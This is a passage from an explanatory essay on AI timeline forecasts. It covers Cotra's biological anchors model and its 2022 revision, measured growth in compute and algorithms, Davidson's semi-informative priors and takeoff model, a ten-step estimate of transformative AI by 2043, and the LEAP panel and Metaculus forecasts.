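If algorithms instead become three times as efficient every year from 2020 and the other trends stay the same, the training run becomes affordable in 2030, more than ten years earlier. By then, however, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of about 90,000, far beyond Cotra's limit of 1,000. With the limit in place, algorithmic progress stops in 2026 and the date moves to 2037 or 2038, so the forecast depends as much on how long fast progress can continue as on how fast it is.

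The forecast date is less sensitive to the compute requirement. On Cotra's original trends, a requirement ten times larger would delay the date by less than three years.

### From one year to a probability for every year

A single requirement gives a single year. Cotra wanted a probability for every year, so she gave each anchor a spread of possible requirements around its median. The probability that a developer can afford to train transformative AI by year *t* is then

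P(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ( S(t) × H(t) × Aᵢ(t) )

*S* is spending in dollars, *H* is FLOP per dollar, and *Aᵢ* is how many times more efficient algorithms have become since 2020. Their product is the budget in FLOP, adjusted to 2020 algorithmic efficiency. *Fᵢ* is the probability that this budget is enough if anchor *i* is the right one, and *wᵢ* is the anchor's weight. In the example above, the budget reaches the genome anchor's median in about 2041, so *F* is then 50%. With a weight of 10%, the anchor adds five percentage points to that year's total.

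Cotra's six anchors together gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reached 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. It cannot exceed 90% in any year because she assigned the remaining 10% to requirements beyond all six anchors.

She thought the curve's early probabilities were too high, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that a company could afford. The later ones seemed too low to her, because researchers would probably have found methods by then that did not depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

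### Why the median moved to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra replaced these dates with earlier ones, which she based on her overall judgement rather than a new calculation.

| Chance of transformative AI | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

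Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. This means that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

The first reason she lists is that she lowered the bar for what a model must do. She had come to think that it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, rather than almost all remote work, because the resulting systems could then develop AI that automates everything else. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems sped up their work tenfold, it would take about one year. Some of the ten-year move therefore reflects a change in what she was forecasting rather than a response to faster progress.

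The lower bar also made short training tasks more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that training for this would be slow. AI that speeds up AI research might not need that ability. It could learn from the huge amount of existing code, which records much of the reasoning behind it. She therefore gave significant weight to a model trained much like GPT-3, with a horizon of about one second, but enlarged to roughly the size of a brain.

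Other reasons for her change were that two more years of larger models had brought no sign that scaling was about to stop working, and that scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In the worked example, correcting this error alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

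Some evidence pointed to a later date. Companies had been slower to turn language models into useful products than she expected, though that changed when ChatGPT came out less than four months after her update. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla results also implied that a model of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed.

Readers found it strange that the new probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that a spending boom raises the probability quickly while it lasts, but that companies could not keep increasing spending at that rate once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. A reader answered that she would have to be very sure when the boom would end to justify such a sharp slowdown at 2040.

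Under this distribution, the 50% date moves later as years pass without transformative AI. If someone still held the 2022 probabilities at the end of 2026 and had learned only that transformative AI had not arrived, removing the 10% for the years through 2026 and rescaling the rest would move their 50% date to about 2045. Anyone who has followed AI since 2022 has learned much more than that. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander supposes that Cotra's own dates are probably earlier than 2040 by now, though he doesn't cite a newer forecast by her.

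### What happened to the three trends

In *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (2025), John Crox compared assumptions like Cotra's with measurements by Epoch AI. The table compares the rates he reports with those Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Growth per year | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
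|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 times | about 2.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Training compute | 1.9 times | 4 to 5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 times | about 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 times | about 12 times |

Other summaries of Epoch AI's data give similar figures. The French AI safety centre CeSIA reports that the training compute of leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says that better training techniques and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. Alexander uses slightly lower annual growth figures, 3.6-fold for training compute and 10.7-fold for effective compute.

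Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on spending and prices, and that her error on algorithms ruined the forecast. The table supports only part of this. Her price forecast was good, but algorithms account for a little more than half of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, and spending accounts for most of the rest. The comparison is a little unfair to her on spending, because she expected it to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, and the measurements mostly cover the years before 2025.

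Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, the subject of the mistake, and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation successive image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. The requirement had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving performance on a narrow benchmark, but not on improving a system that nobody had yet built.

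Cotra's caution explains only part of the error. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, efficiency grows about 1.7 times a year, well short of three times. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room for improvement, whereas later research found much faster gains on hard tasks. If he is right, the study was a poor guide to progress in leading models even before Cotra adjusted its result. Measurements on today's hard tasks could mislead forecasters in the same way once those tasks become easy.

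The faster trends also make the choice of anchor less important. Effective compute takes between two and three years to grow tenfold at Cotra's rates, but less than a year if it grows 12-fold annually. If two people's estimates of the compute required differ by a factor of a million, their forecasts would be about 15 years apart on the old trends and less than six years apart on the new ones, as long as the new trends last.

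They may not last. Crox expects spending to become a serious constraint around 2030, when each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next model and about as much again to serve it to customers.

### Letting AI speed up its own development

Cotra's trends follow a fixed schedule, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson removed this restriction in a 2023 model. In his model, AI that can do some of the work of research speeds up progress in both chips and algorithms. Useful AI also attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The newer AI Futures model includes a similar feedback loop.

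Davidson's model treats the move from ordinary software to general AI as gradual rather than as a jump at a single threshold. His central estimate is that effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 10,000 to get from AI that could do 20% of the tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, the rate in his original model, this would take about ten years without any help from AI. At 12 times a year, it would take less than four. AI's contribution to research shortens both figures, and most of its effect comes near the end, when AI is doing most of the research. When Crox ran the model with newer inputs, effective compute grew more in the two years around full automation than in the decade before.

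Sources give slightly different dates for Davidson's original forecast. Crox says it put AI capable of automating the whole economy at about 2040. Alexander says that adding self-improvement to Cotra's framework moved the median date for general AI from 2053 to 2043. His figures suggest that self-improvement brought the date forward by about ten years, given the slow trends of the time.

Crox's rerun brings the date of full automation forward to about 2030. Replacing Davidson's numbers with Epoch AI's only moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, although Alexander presents the whole shift as the result of that replacement. The rest came from a new estimate of the compute needed to automate every task in AI research. Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of these tasks and worked upwards from there, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³²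 effective FLOP. Both changes together moved the date to late 2028. He then built a central scenario for 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one for 2026 and a conservative one for 2035, and gives 2030 as the mean.

The 2.5% is the weakest number in this calculation. Crox calls it hard to ground in data and thinks anything from 1% to 10% is defensible. He supports the 2.5% with METR tests in which the best models of late 2024 matched human researchers who had about four hours for a research-engineering task. But a model that does well on a self-contained task can't necessarily take over a fixed share of a researcher's job.

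His method also uses little of the biology. Cotra derived the requirement from brains, while Crox derives it from what existing AI can do and an assumed distance to full automation. Brains affect the result only indirectly, because Davidson's estimate of that distance partly reflects how behaviour changes with brain size across animal species. The 2030 date therefore tests Cotra's trends much more than her anchors.

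Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now generally fall in the 2030s. They want independent institutions to check these models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are checked, including by comparing old predictions with outcomes. Crox's work is a useful start, but it largely reflects one author's choice of inputs.

### Is the brain a useful guide?

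Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He did not believe the computation an engineer would need could be estimated from the computation in brains or evolution. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by using more of the materials then available, but by 1920 engineers knew how to build one. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

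Cotra can answer part of this criticism, because she asks when one particular route, training a very large model with known methods, will become affordable. If someone finds a better route, AI will arrive earlier, so her date works as a rough upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes a similar defence on his blog Cold Takes, arguing that the anchors put bounds on the date without pinpointing it. He thinks Cotra mostly agrees. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it doesn't fully defend the forecast. In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that the 2020 figures had been roughly her own overall probabilities, so she was using them as a best guess as well as a limit.

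Alexander finds that no shift as radical as the one Yudkowsky expected had happened by early 2026. Larger training runs and steadily better algorithms had produced most of the progress, as Cotra had assumed. Alexander still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because people would invent better ones in the meantime. The first of these now looks likely.

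Steady progress supports the claim that compute matters, but it does not show how much compute is enough. So far only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been even roughly tested. Crox puts the largest systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. If growth continued at 12-fold a year, the largest systems passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ by the end of 2025, yet no AI has made the economy grow ten times faster. That counts against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%.

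The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude. Alexander defends the estimate despite this range, arguing that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. If he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, the result barely changes. He admits that this could be due to good design or luck.

The evolution anchor is more questionable when people use it as an absolute upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains. A developer repeating the process would have to simulate that environment, which could take far more compute than storing text or running a simple video game. The total could then exceed 10⁴¹ FLOP. This has little effect on the median, but it weakens any claim that compute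 on the scale of evolution would certainly be enough.

The weights are harder to defend, because no data determine them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing her values with his own and getting a median of about 2030. A critic argued that the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, and asked him why he did not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters later. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that intuition still plays a central part.

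A reader who commented on Cotra's announcement argued more broadly that the framework is useful because people can change its assumptions. For example, someone who thinks data will run out before compute can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data collection. The reader compared this with climate modelling, where a model of the causes is better than a line drawn through past temperatures. The comparison is generous, since climate models start from well-tested physics. But the framework did let people find the assumption that failed, which is usually impossible with the respondents' beliefs when a survey date turns out wrong.

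Two critics came close to identifying that assumption in advance. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model, though elaborate, depended on one or two trends, chiefly the falling price of computation, and that its algorithmic forecast was based on very little evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also objected that she used single values rather than ranges for the price and efficiency trends. The final curve therefore left out her uncertainty about algorithms, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

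The draft also left out any event that might halt "the normal progress of AI research". A reader of the 2022 update considered this a serious omission because chip factories are few, expensive and easy for governments to control. The reader argued that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that had assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight. A legislator who uses Cotra's date to decide when a law must be ready is therefore relying on a forecast that assumes regulation won't slow AI down.

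## Low probabilities from past failures and from multiplied steps

The surveys and compute models above give general AI a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040. Two other methods give it only a small chance by then. One starts from the long record of failure to build it, and the other multiplies the probabilities of all the steps that would have to succeed.

### Counting years without success

Before Tom Davidson built his 2023 compute model, he tried to forecast general AI using almost no information about AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually taken as the start of the field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built general AI. Davidson defines general AI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well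 as any human, for no more money. He asks how likely this person should think it is that general AI will arrive by 2036.

Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, like a toss of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Statisticians call these Bernoulli trials, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains.

The classic rule for such problems comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last *N* days, and answered (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By the same rule, after 64 years of failure up to 2020, the chance of general AI was 1 in 66 in the next year and 20% by 2036. But the rule also implies that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. Merely counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure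 to 99%.

Davidson keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1/*N*, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). The chance of failing in that year is therefore (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), in the year after (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. When these are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of success at some point in the next *k* years is

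P = k / (N − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, and 14 years remain until the end of 2040, so the chance of general AI in that period is 14/(299 + 70 + 14), or 3.7%.

This figure is low mainly because a first-trial probability of 1/300 already assumes that general AI will probably take centuries. In 1956, it implied a 50% chance of general AI by 2255. The 70 failures since then only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, which moves the 50% date to 2395. The common argument that researchers have tried for decades and failed is therefore weaker than it sounds. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives general AI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

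The formula gives these chances of general AI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2040:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| 1/100 | 2.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Davidson considers 1650 as a start date because philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around then, and 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's had become affordable. The choice matters most to someone who thought the problem was easy, since that person learns the most from each failure.

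Davidson also tried starting in 5000 BC, which lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%. However, this treats a year in antiquity as equal to a year of modern research. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 amounted to only 139 to 220 modern years.

### Which cases to compare it with

Davidson takes the first-trial probability from four classes of comparable cases. The last column shows the formula's result for the years 2027 to 2040, counting from 1956.

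| Comparison class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/50 (optimistic) or 1/300 (cautious) | 10.5% or 3.7% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 7.7% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 6.6% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 5.5% |

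Davidson considers the first class the most informative. He lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes makes ambitious projects look easier than they are, he lowers his cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant, because proving a theorem is not much like building general AI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

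The same method should also work for other technologies in these classes. A reader who commented on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's announcement of his work, suggested mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Applied to many technologies, the method can predict that too many will arrive, and Davidson's second class is meant to deal with this problem. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a 1 in 50 chance every year, about two should arrive per decade. Davidson expects fewer than one every two decades, which is a reason to choose a lower first-trial probability.

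Another reader, in a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, proposed counting the people who ask when AI will arrive, rather than counting years. If their number keeps doubling, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so during the last doubling before AI arrives, so a typical person asking should expect it soon. The weakness of this argument is that people could have used it in 1970 to reach the same conclusion, and they would have been wrong.

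### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A year of research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1950s. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He assumed that effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

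This multiplies both the past failures and the future attempts by about 2.5. The 70 failures become 174 and the next 14 years become 35 attempts, which gives a chance of about 7% by 2040, nearly double the earlier figure. The chance rises because the 299 in the formula, which represents the forecaster's initial scepticism, stays the same.

Davidson counted each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial. From the image-recognition study that Cotra also used, he estimated that doubling the total research done was worth about five doublings of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute counts for as much as 11 ordinary years of research. He expected compute to grow between 2,000-fold and 2-million-fold from 2020 to 2036, which gave a 7% chance of general AI by 2036 at the low end and 13% at the high end. If compute has instead grown fourfold a year since 2020, the low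 end of the measurements above, it passed 2,000-fold growth in less than six years. A further 10,000-fold increase by 2040 would give a chance of about 8% over that period, and a further 100-million-fold increase about 14%.

Davidson's own estimates for 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
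| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central figure for compute is high partly because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting late. To combine the methods, he initially gave each a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that general AI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had assigned the highest probabilities to success before 2020. The result is an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. His high estimate for 2100 is 35%, so all his estimates put the 50% date after 2100.

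He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if general AI had not arrived by 2025, mostly because five of the sixteen years would have passed. For someone who uses his method, 4.6% is now the relevant figure.

### What a base rate leaves out

Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people who would then consider other evidence, so he ignored what AI systems can do. He admits that some people will consider this evidence the most important, and that his method is less useful when progress can be measured directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 he thought that leaving this evidence out made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from general AI. For a forecaster in 2026, leaving it out more likely makes the figures too low.

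To get from 3.7% to an even chance by 2040, a forecaster has to believe that the evidence left out is about 26 times as likely if general AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. This is less demanding than it sounds, because most of the remaining probability in Davidson's yearly model falls centuries from now. Machines that write software and pass professional exams in 2026 would be very surprising if general AI were still 300 years away, and much less so if it were 30 years away. Recent progress is therefore good evidence against the very late dates, but it helps much less in choosing between 2035 and 2060.

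A reader of the same summary on the forum LessWrong, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, rejected the method completely, arguing that there is no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson answers that the trials don't have to be real. A forecaster can instead choose the chance of success within the first 100 years of effort, which is 25% for a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also simulated a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his original model. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the 25% is still a judgement.

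### Ten steps that must all succeed

Davidson also treated general AI as requiring multiple separate achievements, while keeping the chance of success within the first 100 years at about 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more achievements makes success in the first few decades very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. This requirement lowers the forecast only if the forecaster also believes that several of the achievements are still missing.

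Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an OpenAI engineer writing in a personal capacity, believe that a lot is still missing. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), they estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They list ten necessary events and estimate the probability of each by 2043, assuming the events before it have happened.

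| Event | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI equal to one worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
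| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

The possible disasters affect the result less than the length of the list suggests. Without the last five events, the result is still only 1.1%. If AI were certain to be cheap enough to run, which is the least likely of the ten events, the result would rise to just 2.5%.

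The definition matters much more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI to become far more powerful over the next few decades, and they would give a higher probability to a looser milestone, such as AI as smart as people. They give a 60% chance to their first step, algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But they still disagree with the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. HLMI also covers cost and physical tasks, so it corresponds roughly to their first four steps, which together have a 2.3% chance by 2043 in their estimate. The latest survey puts the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2042.

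### When multiplying goes wrong

Ten steps with a 60% chance each have a combined probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. For the combined probability to reach 50%, each step would need a probability of about 93%. A forecaster who is quite unsure about each step therefore ends up more than 99% sure that the steps will not all happen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that almost any list of ten steps will produce a low probability.

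Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, especially if they forget there may be other ways to reach the goal. Another reader replied that businesses regularly multiply the probabilities of stages to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that this works fairly well. This gives little reassurance about AI forecasts, because a business can measure how many people pass each stage, while nobody has data on how often civilisations manage to build general AI.

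Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes account of the earlier successes, but this is hard to do because the steps are correlated. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps having a 95% chance of success, or hard, with each having a 25% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying ten 60% chances gives 0.6%, but the chance that all ten steps succeed is about 30%, roughly 50 times as high. After the first success, progress is more likely to be easy, so the chance of the second success rises to about 80%. After two successes, the chance of a third is about 90%.

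Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did allow for this. For example, their 46% for chips and power is much higher than the probability they would give without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. A reader doubted that they had adjusted their estimates enough, because they started with a 10% chance of a depression in 20 years and still gave about 10% after assuming a world on its way to very cheap AI workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that general AI can't speed up the construction of the factories needed to train it, although weaker AI systems might help.

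Sometimes success in one step also makes another unnecessary. The most persistent critic in the discussion pointed out that very capable AI could work with existing robots, while weaker AI would need much better ones. He compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average sum by calculating the chance that all five are above average. The sum can be high even when some numbers are low.

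He also objected to the probabilities for wars and other disasters. He argued that the 70% for war only adjusts for something that might delay AI, and that a fair list would also include things that might speed it up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had estimated only the chance of a delay beyond 2043, and that most wars would not cause one. Their reply answers the claim that they exaggerated the effect of war, but their list still has no step that can raise the total probability.

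The biggest disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. The critic thinks AI able to do research would solve many of the remaining problems, including robotics. Sanders thinks researchers are not the main constraint. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, so automating half of their work would be like having 800, which he did not consider a dramatic change. He also argues that companies could already hire many more clever people and choose not to. The steps stay fairly independent if he is right, but if success with algorithms makes most of the other steps much more likely, as the critic's view implies, 0.4% is far too low.

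### The ten steps since 2023

The progress of 2024 to 2026 bears most directly on the first three steps. Better algorithms make the first more likely, and an early success there also helps with the second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI would need years of practice in the real world, where feedback is slow and expensive. Self-driving cars, for example, have needed large fleets and human supervisors, whereas a program can play millions of games of Go against itself overnight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the need for practice would not be an obstacle if general AI already existed in 2023, because 20 years would remain for training. If it arrived in 2038, only about five would remain.

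The 16% for running costs looks the most outdated. It is based on the assumption that software and hardware must together become at least 100,000 times more efficient. If running costs fell as fast as the training trends described above, with algorithms improving threefold and prices 1.35-fold each year, this would take a little over eight years. But running costs may fall at a different rate from training costs, and those trends may slow.

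The compute requirement may also be too high. The critic calculated that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were assuming the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ useful operations per second, whereas Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of 10¹⁵. The critic noted that machines already match people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the compute that the higher estimate implies. Sanders said he could be persuaded to lower the requirement by a factor of 10 or 100, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of this step. The overall probability would then be between 0.6% and 0.9%.

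Recent events have changed the other steps less. Progress in language models is only indirect evidence about robots. Sanders noted that companies rarely use robots controlled remotely by people, even though many people intelligent enough to operate them would do so for very low pay. This suggests that the robots themselves are not good enough. Fast-growing spending on AI makes a massive expansion of chips and power more plausible, but Alexander and Crox both expect shortages or financial limits by about 2030. Three years have also passed without a major war that stopped AI development. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding such a war rises from 70% to about 74% for the remaining 17 years.

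If a reader raises the first three probabilities to 90%, 60% and 50% and leaves the rest alone, the combined probability is about 2.8%, seven times the original figure but still far below the survey forecasts. The reader can get close to an even chance only by deciding that robots, chips and power are not really separate obstacles, perhaps because AI would do much of the work of overcoming them.

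## Forecasting panels and platforms

Some forecasters answer precisely worded questions and receive a score once the answer is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores 0.01, while someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81, so lower is better. These scores measure accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a score for the arrival of general AI, so a good record is only indirect evidence that a forecaster's predicted date for it is right.

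Three such groups have published dates for general AI: an expert panel called LEAP, the forecasting platform Metaculus and a small team called Samotsvety. The dates by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving range from 2030 to about 2057.

### What the LEAP panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and covered general AI.

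The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

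LEAP's milestone is easier to reach than HLMI in that the machine can cost more than a human worker and doesn't have to do physical work. It is harder in that the machine is compared with people near the top of each profession, and a system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count. A footnote in the same post instead describes the milestone as a commercial system beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher human standard, though it may allow more exceptions.

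The panellists also forecast when the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises LEAP for asking what panellists will say instead of what will happen. The post also mentions a possible defence, which is that people may answer more honestly when asked about other people's opinions. The wording probably makes the forecast dates for general AI somewhat later, because experts could argue for years about whether a system meets the standard in "every" occupation.

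### Why 2050 is not the panel's 50% date

The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree by 2100. To put it back, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

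| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The same calculation gives about a 22% chance by 2040. The institute's summary has no quartiles for superforecasters, but if their answers are spread like the experts', their overall 50% date is about 2054.

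These results are approximate, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. Still, the condition matters a lot. If the chance before 2100 were 60% instead of 80%, an overall chance of 50% would require a conditional chance of 83%, which the panel's curve reaches only after 2065. If the chance before 2100 were below 50%, the overall chance would not reach 50% this century.

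In its own heading, the institute says that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition. Comparing that year with the AI Impacts date of 2042 gives a gap of eight years, but the two 50% dates are about 15 years apart.

The median also hides much disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we knew which experts to trust.

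LEAP panellists expect AI to matter a great deal even without AGI. The institute asked where AI will rank in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological importance, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10, well above the median forecast of a 22% chance of AGI by 2040. Part of the difference may arise because a few very high answers can raise an average more than a median. Some experts probably also believe that AI could change society as much as agriculture did while still failing at a few occupations.

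### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus is open to anyone, and its forecasters choose which questions to answer. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and journalists often confuse the two.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, such a system must do things that a typical university graduate finds easy. It must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from a picture and without explicit training for it. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must have all these skills and be able to explain how it works.

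The harder question sets four tests for "general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, describes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio while the judges try to expose the machine. A post preserved by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, summarises the other three:

- The system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
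- It must average 90% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each.
- It must solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

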